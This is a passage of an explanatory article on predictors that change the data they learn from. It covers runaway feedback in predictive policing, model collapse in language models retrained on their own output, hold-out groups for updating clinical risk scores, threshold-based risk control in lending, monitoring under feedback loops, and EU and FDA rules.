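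*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) models this process with an urn that contains balls of two colours, one colour for each neighbourhood. Each day, the police draw a ball, put it back, and patrol the neighbourhood it represents. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

Suppose that a patrol discovers a crime on 60 per cent of days in neighbourhood A and on 40 per cent of days in neighbourhood B. A fair allocation, in proportion to these rates, would send 60 per cent of patrols to A. Suppose instead that each patrol's destination is decided by drawing a ball from an urn and replacing it, and that each recorded crime adds a ball for that neighbourhood. If the urn starts with ten balls for each neighbourhood, half the patrols go to A at first, and A supplies 60 per cent of new records. These records increase A's share of patrols,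 which leads to still more records there. If the number of balls for each neighbourhood grows at its average rate, the urn will contain 10,000 balls for A by the time it contains 1,000 for B. About 91 per cent of patrols will then go to A, and 94 per cent of new records will come from there.

Over time, A's share of patrols approaches 100 per cent, although its crime rate is only one and a half times B's. A police force that checked its forecasts against its own records would find that a growing share of crime occurred where the system had predicted it. If the two neighbourhoods had equal crime rates, the result would depend on chance. With one ball of each colour at the start, A's final share would be equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100 per cent, and early discoveries would largely determine it.

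The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose makes a discovery count for less if the police were more likely to be there to make it. When officers discover a crime in A, they add a ball only with a probability equal to B's current share of the urn, and the reverse for B. Let A's share be s. On an average day, the number of balls added for A is

s × 0.6 × (1 − s),

and the number added for B is

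(1 − s) × 0.4 × s.

The factor s(1 − s) is the same in both, so 60 per cent of new balls are for A regardless of the current allocation. The urn's share for A therefore approaches the correct 60 per cent.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol, a commercial policing system, using crime data from Oakland, California. The simulation showed the same runaway pattern, and their correction prevented it. Because residents report crimes whether or not a patrol is nearby, including their reports reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

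In the urn model, the distortion grows with the number of records, which supports the claim that more data cannot repair a distorted sample. The model also shows that a trainer who knows how the sample was distorted can avoid the loss. The police know the probability with which they sent each patrol, so they can correct for it. But the correction covers only the recording of crime. If patrols also deter crime, or if officers in one neighbourhood record offences that officers elsewhere would ignore, the corrected share would still mismeasure how much crime people would commit without the patrols.

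### School warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System is the clearest case of a predictor that stayed accurate in use, but it may have had very little effect. It predicts which public school pupils are at risk of not graduating, so that schools can help them in time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated it with nearly ten years of state data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*.

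They found that the system ranked pupils accurately by their risk of dropping out. To estimate its effect on graduation, they compared pupils just above and just below the cut-offs between risk labels. The estimates suggested that the system might have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but they were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

These results are compatible with the view that a predictor can remain accurate while influencing what it predicts, but they hardly test it. If the labels did not change who graduated, the response function was flat and this was an ordinary prediction problem. If the system had helped many pupils, its forecasts would have looked worse, as the successful hospital model's did. The comparison also measures the effect of a label only on pupils close to a cut-off. It could miss a larger effect on pupils at very high risk, or on whole schools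 that changed how they worked after adopting the system.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues also argue that targeting help using only information about pupils' schools and districts could be just as efficient as using individual forecasts, even if those forecasts are accurate and the help works. In Wisconsin, the forecasts' accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how much they contributed.

### Language models trained on their own output

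Language models learn to predict the next word from large collections of writing. People publish text that these models produce, and developers may then use it to train the next generation. ACP Internist reports that an editorial published alongside Vaid and colleagues' hospital study compared the problem in that study with this one, noting that language models collapse when repeatedly trained on their own output.

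In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next version on that text, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original articles, later versions were much worse at predicting real text, and some of their output was repetitive nonsense. When they kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in each round, performance declined only slightly.

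Models retrained on their own output can lose rare cases. Suppose one sentence in 100 mentions an unusual topic, and each generation of the model is trained on 100 sentences written by the one before. The chance that none of those sentences mentions the topic is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Once the topic has disappeared, a model trained only on the latest text cannot recover it. A larger sample delays the loss, but chance errors still accumulate over generations. The model's limited ability to represent the text adds further errors.

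The experiment replaced the old data in every round, as the hospital in the first example did. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested training each new model on the original data plus all the data generated so far. In their experiments with models of text, images and molecules, performance worsened over the generations when new data replaced the old, but accumulating the data prevented the collapse.

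They also proved the difference for linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. If each generation replaces the data, the error due to noise grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten generations it is ten times the error of the first. If the data accumulate, the batch added in round i makes up only 1/i of the collection, and its noise contributes a share of 1/i² to the squared error. The total is then at most

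1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the error of the first generation, however many generations follow.

Models lose knowledge of the original population if their own output replaces the data that came from it, but a developer who keeps the original data can prevent most of the loss. This supports a limited version of the view that influence makes learning harder. Keeping the original data also helps under Rodemann and colleagues' bounds, because a trainer who still has the first sample can return to the first model.

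A bounded error can still be larger than it needs to be. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) analyse regression on a mixture of real and generated data and find that even a small fixed fraction of generated data, such as 1 per cent, can stop performance from improving as the training set grows. This resembles Rodemann and colleagues' response term, but the result concerns the error itself and not only an upper bound on it.

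Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that the error need not grow without limit over the generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues show that it may stay above the level possible with only real data. Both groups controlled which data were real, but developers who collect text from the web usually don't know which of it a model wrote. People also often select or correct a model's output before they publish it. This editing could add information that the model lacked, so experiments on unedited output may overstate the damage.

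## How to deploy and monitor a predictor that changes its data

A job centre with a new model can limit the model's influence, correct for it or experiment with it, and views differ on which is best. If influence makes learning harder, the centre should show predictions to few people, collect most of its data from everyone else and keep the first model. If the model can predict accurately despite its influence, the centre should publish a forecast, observe the outcomes and adjust the forecast until the two match. Those who favour experiments want the centre to vary its forecasts on purpose. Writers who worry that the model could steer outcomes care more about how the centre scores it, and would use only outcomes it could not have influenced.

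Part of the disagreement over how to deploy such a predictor is about aims. Fybish and Susnjak report that Khosrowi distinguishes an appraisal view, which treats influence as a possible benefit, from a mitigation view, on which the forecaster should model people's reactions and counteract them. Khosrowi accepts neither, because the first may let values undermine a model's credibility and the second may give up a forecast's possible benefits.

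Dividing people at random settles much of the dispute about learning. Suppose the job centre whose response is 0.8 − 0.6p withholds the forecast for 1,000 of its 10,000 clients, chosen at random, who then get no training, and applies a forecast of 0.5 to the rest. About 80 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second stay unemployed. The centre now has fresh records of untrained clients and an accurate forecast for the others. It can also use the hold-out group as an experiment to calculate the slope, (0.5 − 0.8)/0.5 = −0.6, with a standard error of about 0.03.

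Some people still have to go without the forecast, and the centre must still choose which records to retrain on. An alarm should be retrained on records from the hold-out group, because it should report what the risk would be if nobody acted, while a public forecast should be retrained on records from people who have received it.

### A staged release

The centre first runs the model without showing anyone its forecasts. The software stores a forecast for each new client, while staff assign training as before. Once the outcomes are known, the centre can compare them with forecasts that influenced nobody. It can find ordinary faults this way, such as missing inputs, but it can't learn how people respond to the forecasts. The forecast of 0.8 would have been exactly right at this stage, then wrong by 48 points once it was in use.

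Next, the centre releases the forecasts to a random group. Rodemann and colleagues mention trials in Bavaria alone and in randomly selected job centres. Random selection is safer, because Bavarian offices may respond differently from the rest of Germany. Choosing individual clients at random gives the most precise comparison, but the result is misleading if a caseworker who sees some clients' forecasts starts to treat the others differently. Choosing whole offices avoids this problem but requires more clients. If each office has 100 clients and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.02, the agency needs about three times as many clients (1 + 99 × 0.02) for the same precision. To find out whether the effect changes with scale, as it would if clients competed for the same vacancies, the agency can release forecasts for 10 per cent of clients in some towns and 50 per cent in others.

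For everyone in the trial, the centre records the client's features at the time, the model's version, the forecast, who saw it, what they did about it and what happened to the client. It also records the probability that the lottery would put the client in the release group, because later corrections need it. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) points out a gap that remains even in complete records: nobody can state exactly how far a risk score influenced a surgeon's decision to operate. Comparing the groups avoids this problem because it does not require tracing individual decisions.

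The comparison also improves the measurement of the response rate. Suppose 400 of 5,000 clients in the release group have changed records after two weeks, compared with 150 of 5,000 in the hold-out group. The raw rate is 8 per cent, but 3 per cent would have changed anyway, so the forecasts account for a difference of 5 points, give or take 0.9. The share of clients affected is at least this large, and it is larger if the forecasts prevented some changes as well as causing others.

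Throughout the trial, the centre keeps the first model and its training data, following the advice in Corollary 3.11. If a retrained model turns out worse, the centre can go back to the first one. But the old data become less useful as the labour market changes, and only the hold-out group supplies new records that the forecasts have not influenced.

The centre then decides whether to widen the release or retrain the model. It has reason to widen the release if clients in the release group do better than those in the hold-out group and the unseen forecasts for the hold-out group still match its outcomes. If those forecasts no longer match, the world has changed and the model needs retraining. If they still match but the release group's forecasts are wrong, people have responded to the forecasts, which is not a reason to retrain a model that decides who needs help.

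Before the trial, the centre should decide what evidence would make it stop. The clearest reason to stop is that outcomes in the release group, or in any large subgroup of it, are worse by more than an agreed margin. A second is that the effect shrinks or reverses in towns where more people receive forecasts, because the trial is then a poor guide to a full release. A third is that each retraining changes the forecasts more than the last one did. The centre should also stop if it finds that staff have been looking up forecasts for the hold-out group, because that group is then no longer a valid comparison. None of these rules helps with a forecast that can do irreversible damage at its first release, such as a forecast of a bank run.

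### How many people to hold out

A larger hold-out group makes the next model more accurate but leaves more people without the current one. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, express the total cost of holding out n people as

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Here N is the total number of people in the hold-out group and the group that later uses the updated score. The loss per person, which might be measured in cases of a disease, is k₁ without a score and k₂(n) with a score fitted to n people. As n grows, k₂(n) falls, steeply at first and then more slowly. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that under these conditions the hold-out group has a single best size, which is always larger than the size at which the new score starts to do better than no score.

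In one of their invented examples, N is 100,000, k₁ is 0.4 and k₂(n) is 10,000/n^1.2 + 0.2. The table shows the formula's results for four sizes.

| People held out | Cost per person with the new score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.564 | 55,600 |
| 10,000 | 0.358 | 36,300 |
| 27,000 | 0.248 | 28,900 |
| 60,000 | 0.218 | 32,700 |

Without any score, the total would be 40,000. Holding out only 5,000 people makes it higher, because a score fitted to so few people does more harm than good. The total is lowest when about 27,000 people are held out. Holding out more than twice that number raises the total by 13 per cent, but holding out fewer than half that number raises it by 25 per cent, so Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring towards a larger group.

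The paper's realistic example is the ASPRE score, which estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors give it only to women at high risk. The example assumes 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new score every five years, which makes N about 400,000. It also assumes that the tenth of women with the highest estimated risk get aspirin. Its formulas imply that aspirin prevents 63 per cent of these women's cases, although the text says that it reduces the risk to 63 per cent.

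The best hold-out group has 10,271 women, 2.6 per cent of the total, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. The expected number of cases over five years is then 8,172. A second method, which assumes less about the shape of k₂(n), gives 13,313 women and 8,164 cases, so the exact size of the group has little effect on the expected number of cases here.

The number of extra cases in the hold-out group depends on k₁, the case rate among women without the score, which the paper gives as both 0.0235 and 0.022. The expected total implies a rate of about 0.0204 among women with the new score. The 10,271 held-out women would have about 32 more cases than if they had the score, or about 17 more with the lower figure for k₁. If none of the 400,000 women had a score, there would be about 1,230 more cases, or 630 with the lower figure. These numbers support using a hold-out group,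 but they rest on a learning curve from synthetic data, because Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues had no access to the original records.

They also compare how the total cost of different updating methods grows with the population size, N. Keeping an outdated score, or refitting it to records that it has influenced, leaves an error that affects everyone, so the cost grows at least in proportion to N. With a hold-out group and increasingly frequent updates, the cost can grow in proportion to N^(2/3), so a population eight times as large has four times the cost instead of at least eight. The proof assumes that true risks drift over time and that the cost per person is proportional to the score's squared error.

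Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues go further and call it essentially impossible to do as well without a hold-out group. Their argument assumes that the operator sees only outcomes under the score in use and has no other information about the response. The job centre that varied its forecasts had such information, because it knew that its response was a straight line. The impossibility claim is much stronger where nobody knows the shape of the response. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also rule out learning from patients who received a score but no treatment, because doctors left those patients untreated for a reason, often a low score.

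### Who goes without the score

Patients in a hold-out group can still get every treatment, but their doctors decide without the score. Chislett and colleagues compare three ways of choosing these patients. A simple random sample represents the population and spreads the burden evenly, but only if nobody can refuse, since refusals would distort the sample. Choosing whole hospitals lets each doctor use the same information for every patient, but care then depends on where people live. Volunteers have agreed to go without the score, but they seldom resemble other patients, so a score fitted to their data may work badly for groups that volunteer less.

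The people who go without a score are also mostly not those who benefit, because the improved score comes into use after the hold-out period. Chislett and colleagues argue that an organisation responsible for all patients may have good reason to accept this, even though an individual doctor wants to use every available score. But they say that even consent may not justify withholding a score when doing so could directly harm someone. If nobody may go without the score, k₁ in the cost formula is infinite, and the operator must accept a less accurate score for everyone. Hold-out groups are easiest to defend for mild conditions that doctors already recognise well.

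### Widening a release under a fixed limit on risk

Some operators care more about keeping harm below a set level at every stage than about finding the best model. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for this that leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only a threshold λ, where a higher value is more cautious. In the paper's lending example, a bank automatically approves applicants whose predicted risk of default is at most 1 − λ and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The loss is the share of all applicants who get automatic approval and then default. It is zero at the safe threshold, λ = 1.

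The bank chooses a maximum loss α and starts at the safe threshold. In each round it does the following.

1. It collects n new cases while the current threshold is in use.
2. For every lower threshold λ, it adds the average loss that λ would have caused on those cases, an allowance c for chance, and a guard τ × (current threshold − λ) against people's reactions.
3. It moves to the lowest threshold at which this sum is no more than α.
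4. If the move is smaller than a minimum step, it stops. Otherwise it starts another round.

Suppose that α is 5 per cent, c is 0.5 per cent and τ is 0.1, that applicants turn out not to react, and that a threshold of λ causes a loss of 0.1 × (1 − λ). From λ = 1, the bank can move to 0.775, where the loss is 2.25 per cent, the allowance 0.5 per cent and the guard another 2.25 per cent. It then collects new data after each move and lowers the threshold to 0.66, 0.61 and 0.58. The guard covers only the next move, so it shrinks with the steps, and data from the new threshold replace the bank's guess about the effect of the previous move. With a minimum step of 0.05, the bank stops at 0.58, where the loss is 4.2 per cent.

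Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss stays at or below α at every threshold the bank uses. The final loss is also no more than a chosen margin below α, so the bank does not end up far more cautious than necessary. The minimum step is (margin − 2c)/(2τ). If the margin is too small for the amount of data, no suitable step exists and the procedure returns the safe threshold.

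The guarantee requires that raising the threshold never increases the loss on any case, that moving the threshold shifts the distribution of losses by at most γ times the size of the move, and that τ is at least γ. Nobody knows γ before release, and the ε in Rodemann and colleagues' bounds poses the same difficulty. Li and colleagues suggest estimating γ's likely range from knowledge of the field and choosing τ high enough to cover it. A trial with varied thresholds would help to estimate γ, so a cautious release still depends partly on such experiments, even though it seems to replace them.

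Their test used real credit records and simulated reactions, in which applicants lowered their predicted risk by up to 0.3 if that would get them approved. With 2,000 cases in each round and a limit of 0.3, the method kept the loss under control whenever τ was at least γ, and also for some smaller values. In the simulation, the bank saw every applicant's outcome. A real bank's reviewers refuse some loans, so the bank would also face the problem of selective labels.

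The method controls whatever loss the operator chooses. If a hospital chose prediction error, a model that harms patients predictably could stay within the limit. The loss therefore has to measure the harm itself, such as deaths, and the hospital has to know already how much harm the safe setting causes.

### What ordinary monitoring misses

Hospitals often check an alarm by its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the predicted outcome, and its negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who do not. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) explain why both figures are misleading once doctors act on the alarm. Their example is a model that predicts whether a discharged patient will be readmitted within 30 days.

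Follow-up care can make the model seem worse at finding patients at risk and better at clearing the others, even if the model has not changed. Suppose that it flags 200 of 1,000 patients, and that 100 of the 200 would return without follow-up. Its positive predictive value without follow-up is then 50 per cent. Doctors arrange follow-up for the 160 who look worst, 88 of whom would otherwise return. Of the other 40, 12 return, so an analyst who looks only at them gets 30 per cent. If follow-up prevents half the readmissions, an analyst who looks at all 200 gets 28 per cent. Among the 800 unflagged patients, 80 would return without follow-up, so the negative predictive value is 90 per cent. But if doctors also follow up 100 of these patients, 30 of whom would otherwise return, the negative predictive value among the remaining 700 is 93 per cent.

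Assigning follow-up by lottery removes the distortion. If each of 200 flagged patients has a 20 per cent chance of getting no follow-up, about 40 go without and 20 of them return. Counting each of the 40 five times gives 100 returns in 200, which is the true rate without follow-up. If doctors decide who gets follow-up, analysts can estimate each patient's chance of getting it from the records and weight the patients accordingly. This works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome, and if some patients of every kind go without follow-up. The more accurate the model, the more likely doctors are to follow up everyone it flags, so there may be no patients without follow-up to count.

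Feng and colleagues simulated monitoring with and without such a lottery. They compared checks of the positive and negative predictive values, both overall and within subgroups, with a check of whether the forecasts were too extreme for any subgroup. Each procedure kept a running total of shortfalls and raised an alarm when the total passed a limit. Uncorrected monitoring reacted fastest when the model got worse for everybody, partly because the model's use had already lowered the positive predictive value, but it was among the slowest in other cases. The check for extreme forecasts was consistently the best of the corrected methods and worked about equally well without a lottery, though it still assumed complete records.

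These corrections show whether the forecasts are still accurate, but not whether the score helps patients. To measure that, the hospital has to compare outcomes between patients whose doctors see the score and a random hold-out group whose doctors don't. With both checks, the hospital can distinguish cases that look the same in ordinary monitoring.

| Accuracy in use | Forecasts in the hold-out group | Outcomes with the score, compared with the hold-out group | Likely explanation |
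|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Still correct | Better | The warnings worked |
| Falls | Wrong | About the same | Patients, care or records have changed |
| Steady or rising | Correct, or wrong after retraining | Worse | The forecasts fulfil themselves and do harm |
| Steady | Still correct | About the same | The score changes little |

The heart-condition model belongs in the first row and the radiotherapy model in the third. Once retraining has restored the radiotherapy model's calibration, a comparison with a hold-out group that still receives the treatment would reveal the harm.

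Steady calibration is more informative before retraining, since van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model calibrated both before and after release has not changed the outcomes it predicts. But the hospital must check calibration for each kind of patient. If using the score caused 30 extra deaths in one group and prevented 30 in another, the overall death rate would still match the overall forecast. The hospital should therefore compare outcomes with forecasts within each band of predicted risk, and record how often doctors act on the score in each band. If they almost never do, the score cannot explain much of a change in outcomes.

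The smaller the effect, the more people the comparison needs. A fall in survival from 50 to 20 per cent, as in the radiotherapy example, would show up with 50 patients in each group. A hospital would need about 13,500 patients in each group to reliably detect a fall in readmissions from 10 to 9 per cent. The best hold-out size for updating a score can be too small for this comparison. In the pre-eclampsia example, the 10,271 held-out women would be enough to refit the score but might not be enough to show whether it helps, because the expected difference between them and the others is only one to two standard errors, depending on which value of k₁ is right.

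### What the law requires

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loop. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which matters in hospitals where one model's warnings change another model's data.

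The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the Act to postpone the high-risk duties. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the postponement as the amendment's most consequential change. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Monitoring under Article 72 checks compliance with the same requirements, so it has little practical effect before those dates.

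Neither article specifies a hold-out group, a response rate or any other measure of influence. Article 15(4) refers to biased outputs, but the heart-condition model's first forecasts were correct and still distorted the data for the next model. The phrase "continue to learn" may also not cover a model that its owner refits once a year and releases as a new version. Under Article 72, a provider could collect years of accuracy figures from records the model had influenced and still not know whether a drop in accuracy meant the model was failing or succeeding.

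In the United States, the FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024, lets a manufacturer get advance approval for changes to an AI device and then make them without a new application. The plan describes the changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. These three parts do not in themselves call for data from patients whom the device has not influenced, so a retrained model could pass its tests on records that its predecessor had distorted. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues raised this concern about the FDA's 2019 proposals, warning that bias from updating could go undetected. They also note that in the United Kingdom a score that prescribes treatment counts as a medical device, so developers offer many scores for information only. Doctors can still act on such a score and so change its data in the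 same way.
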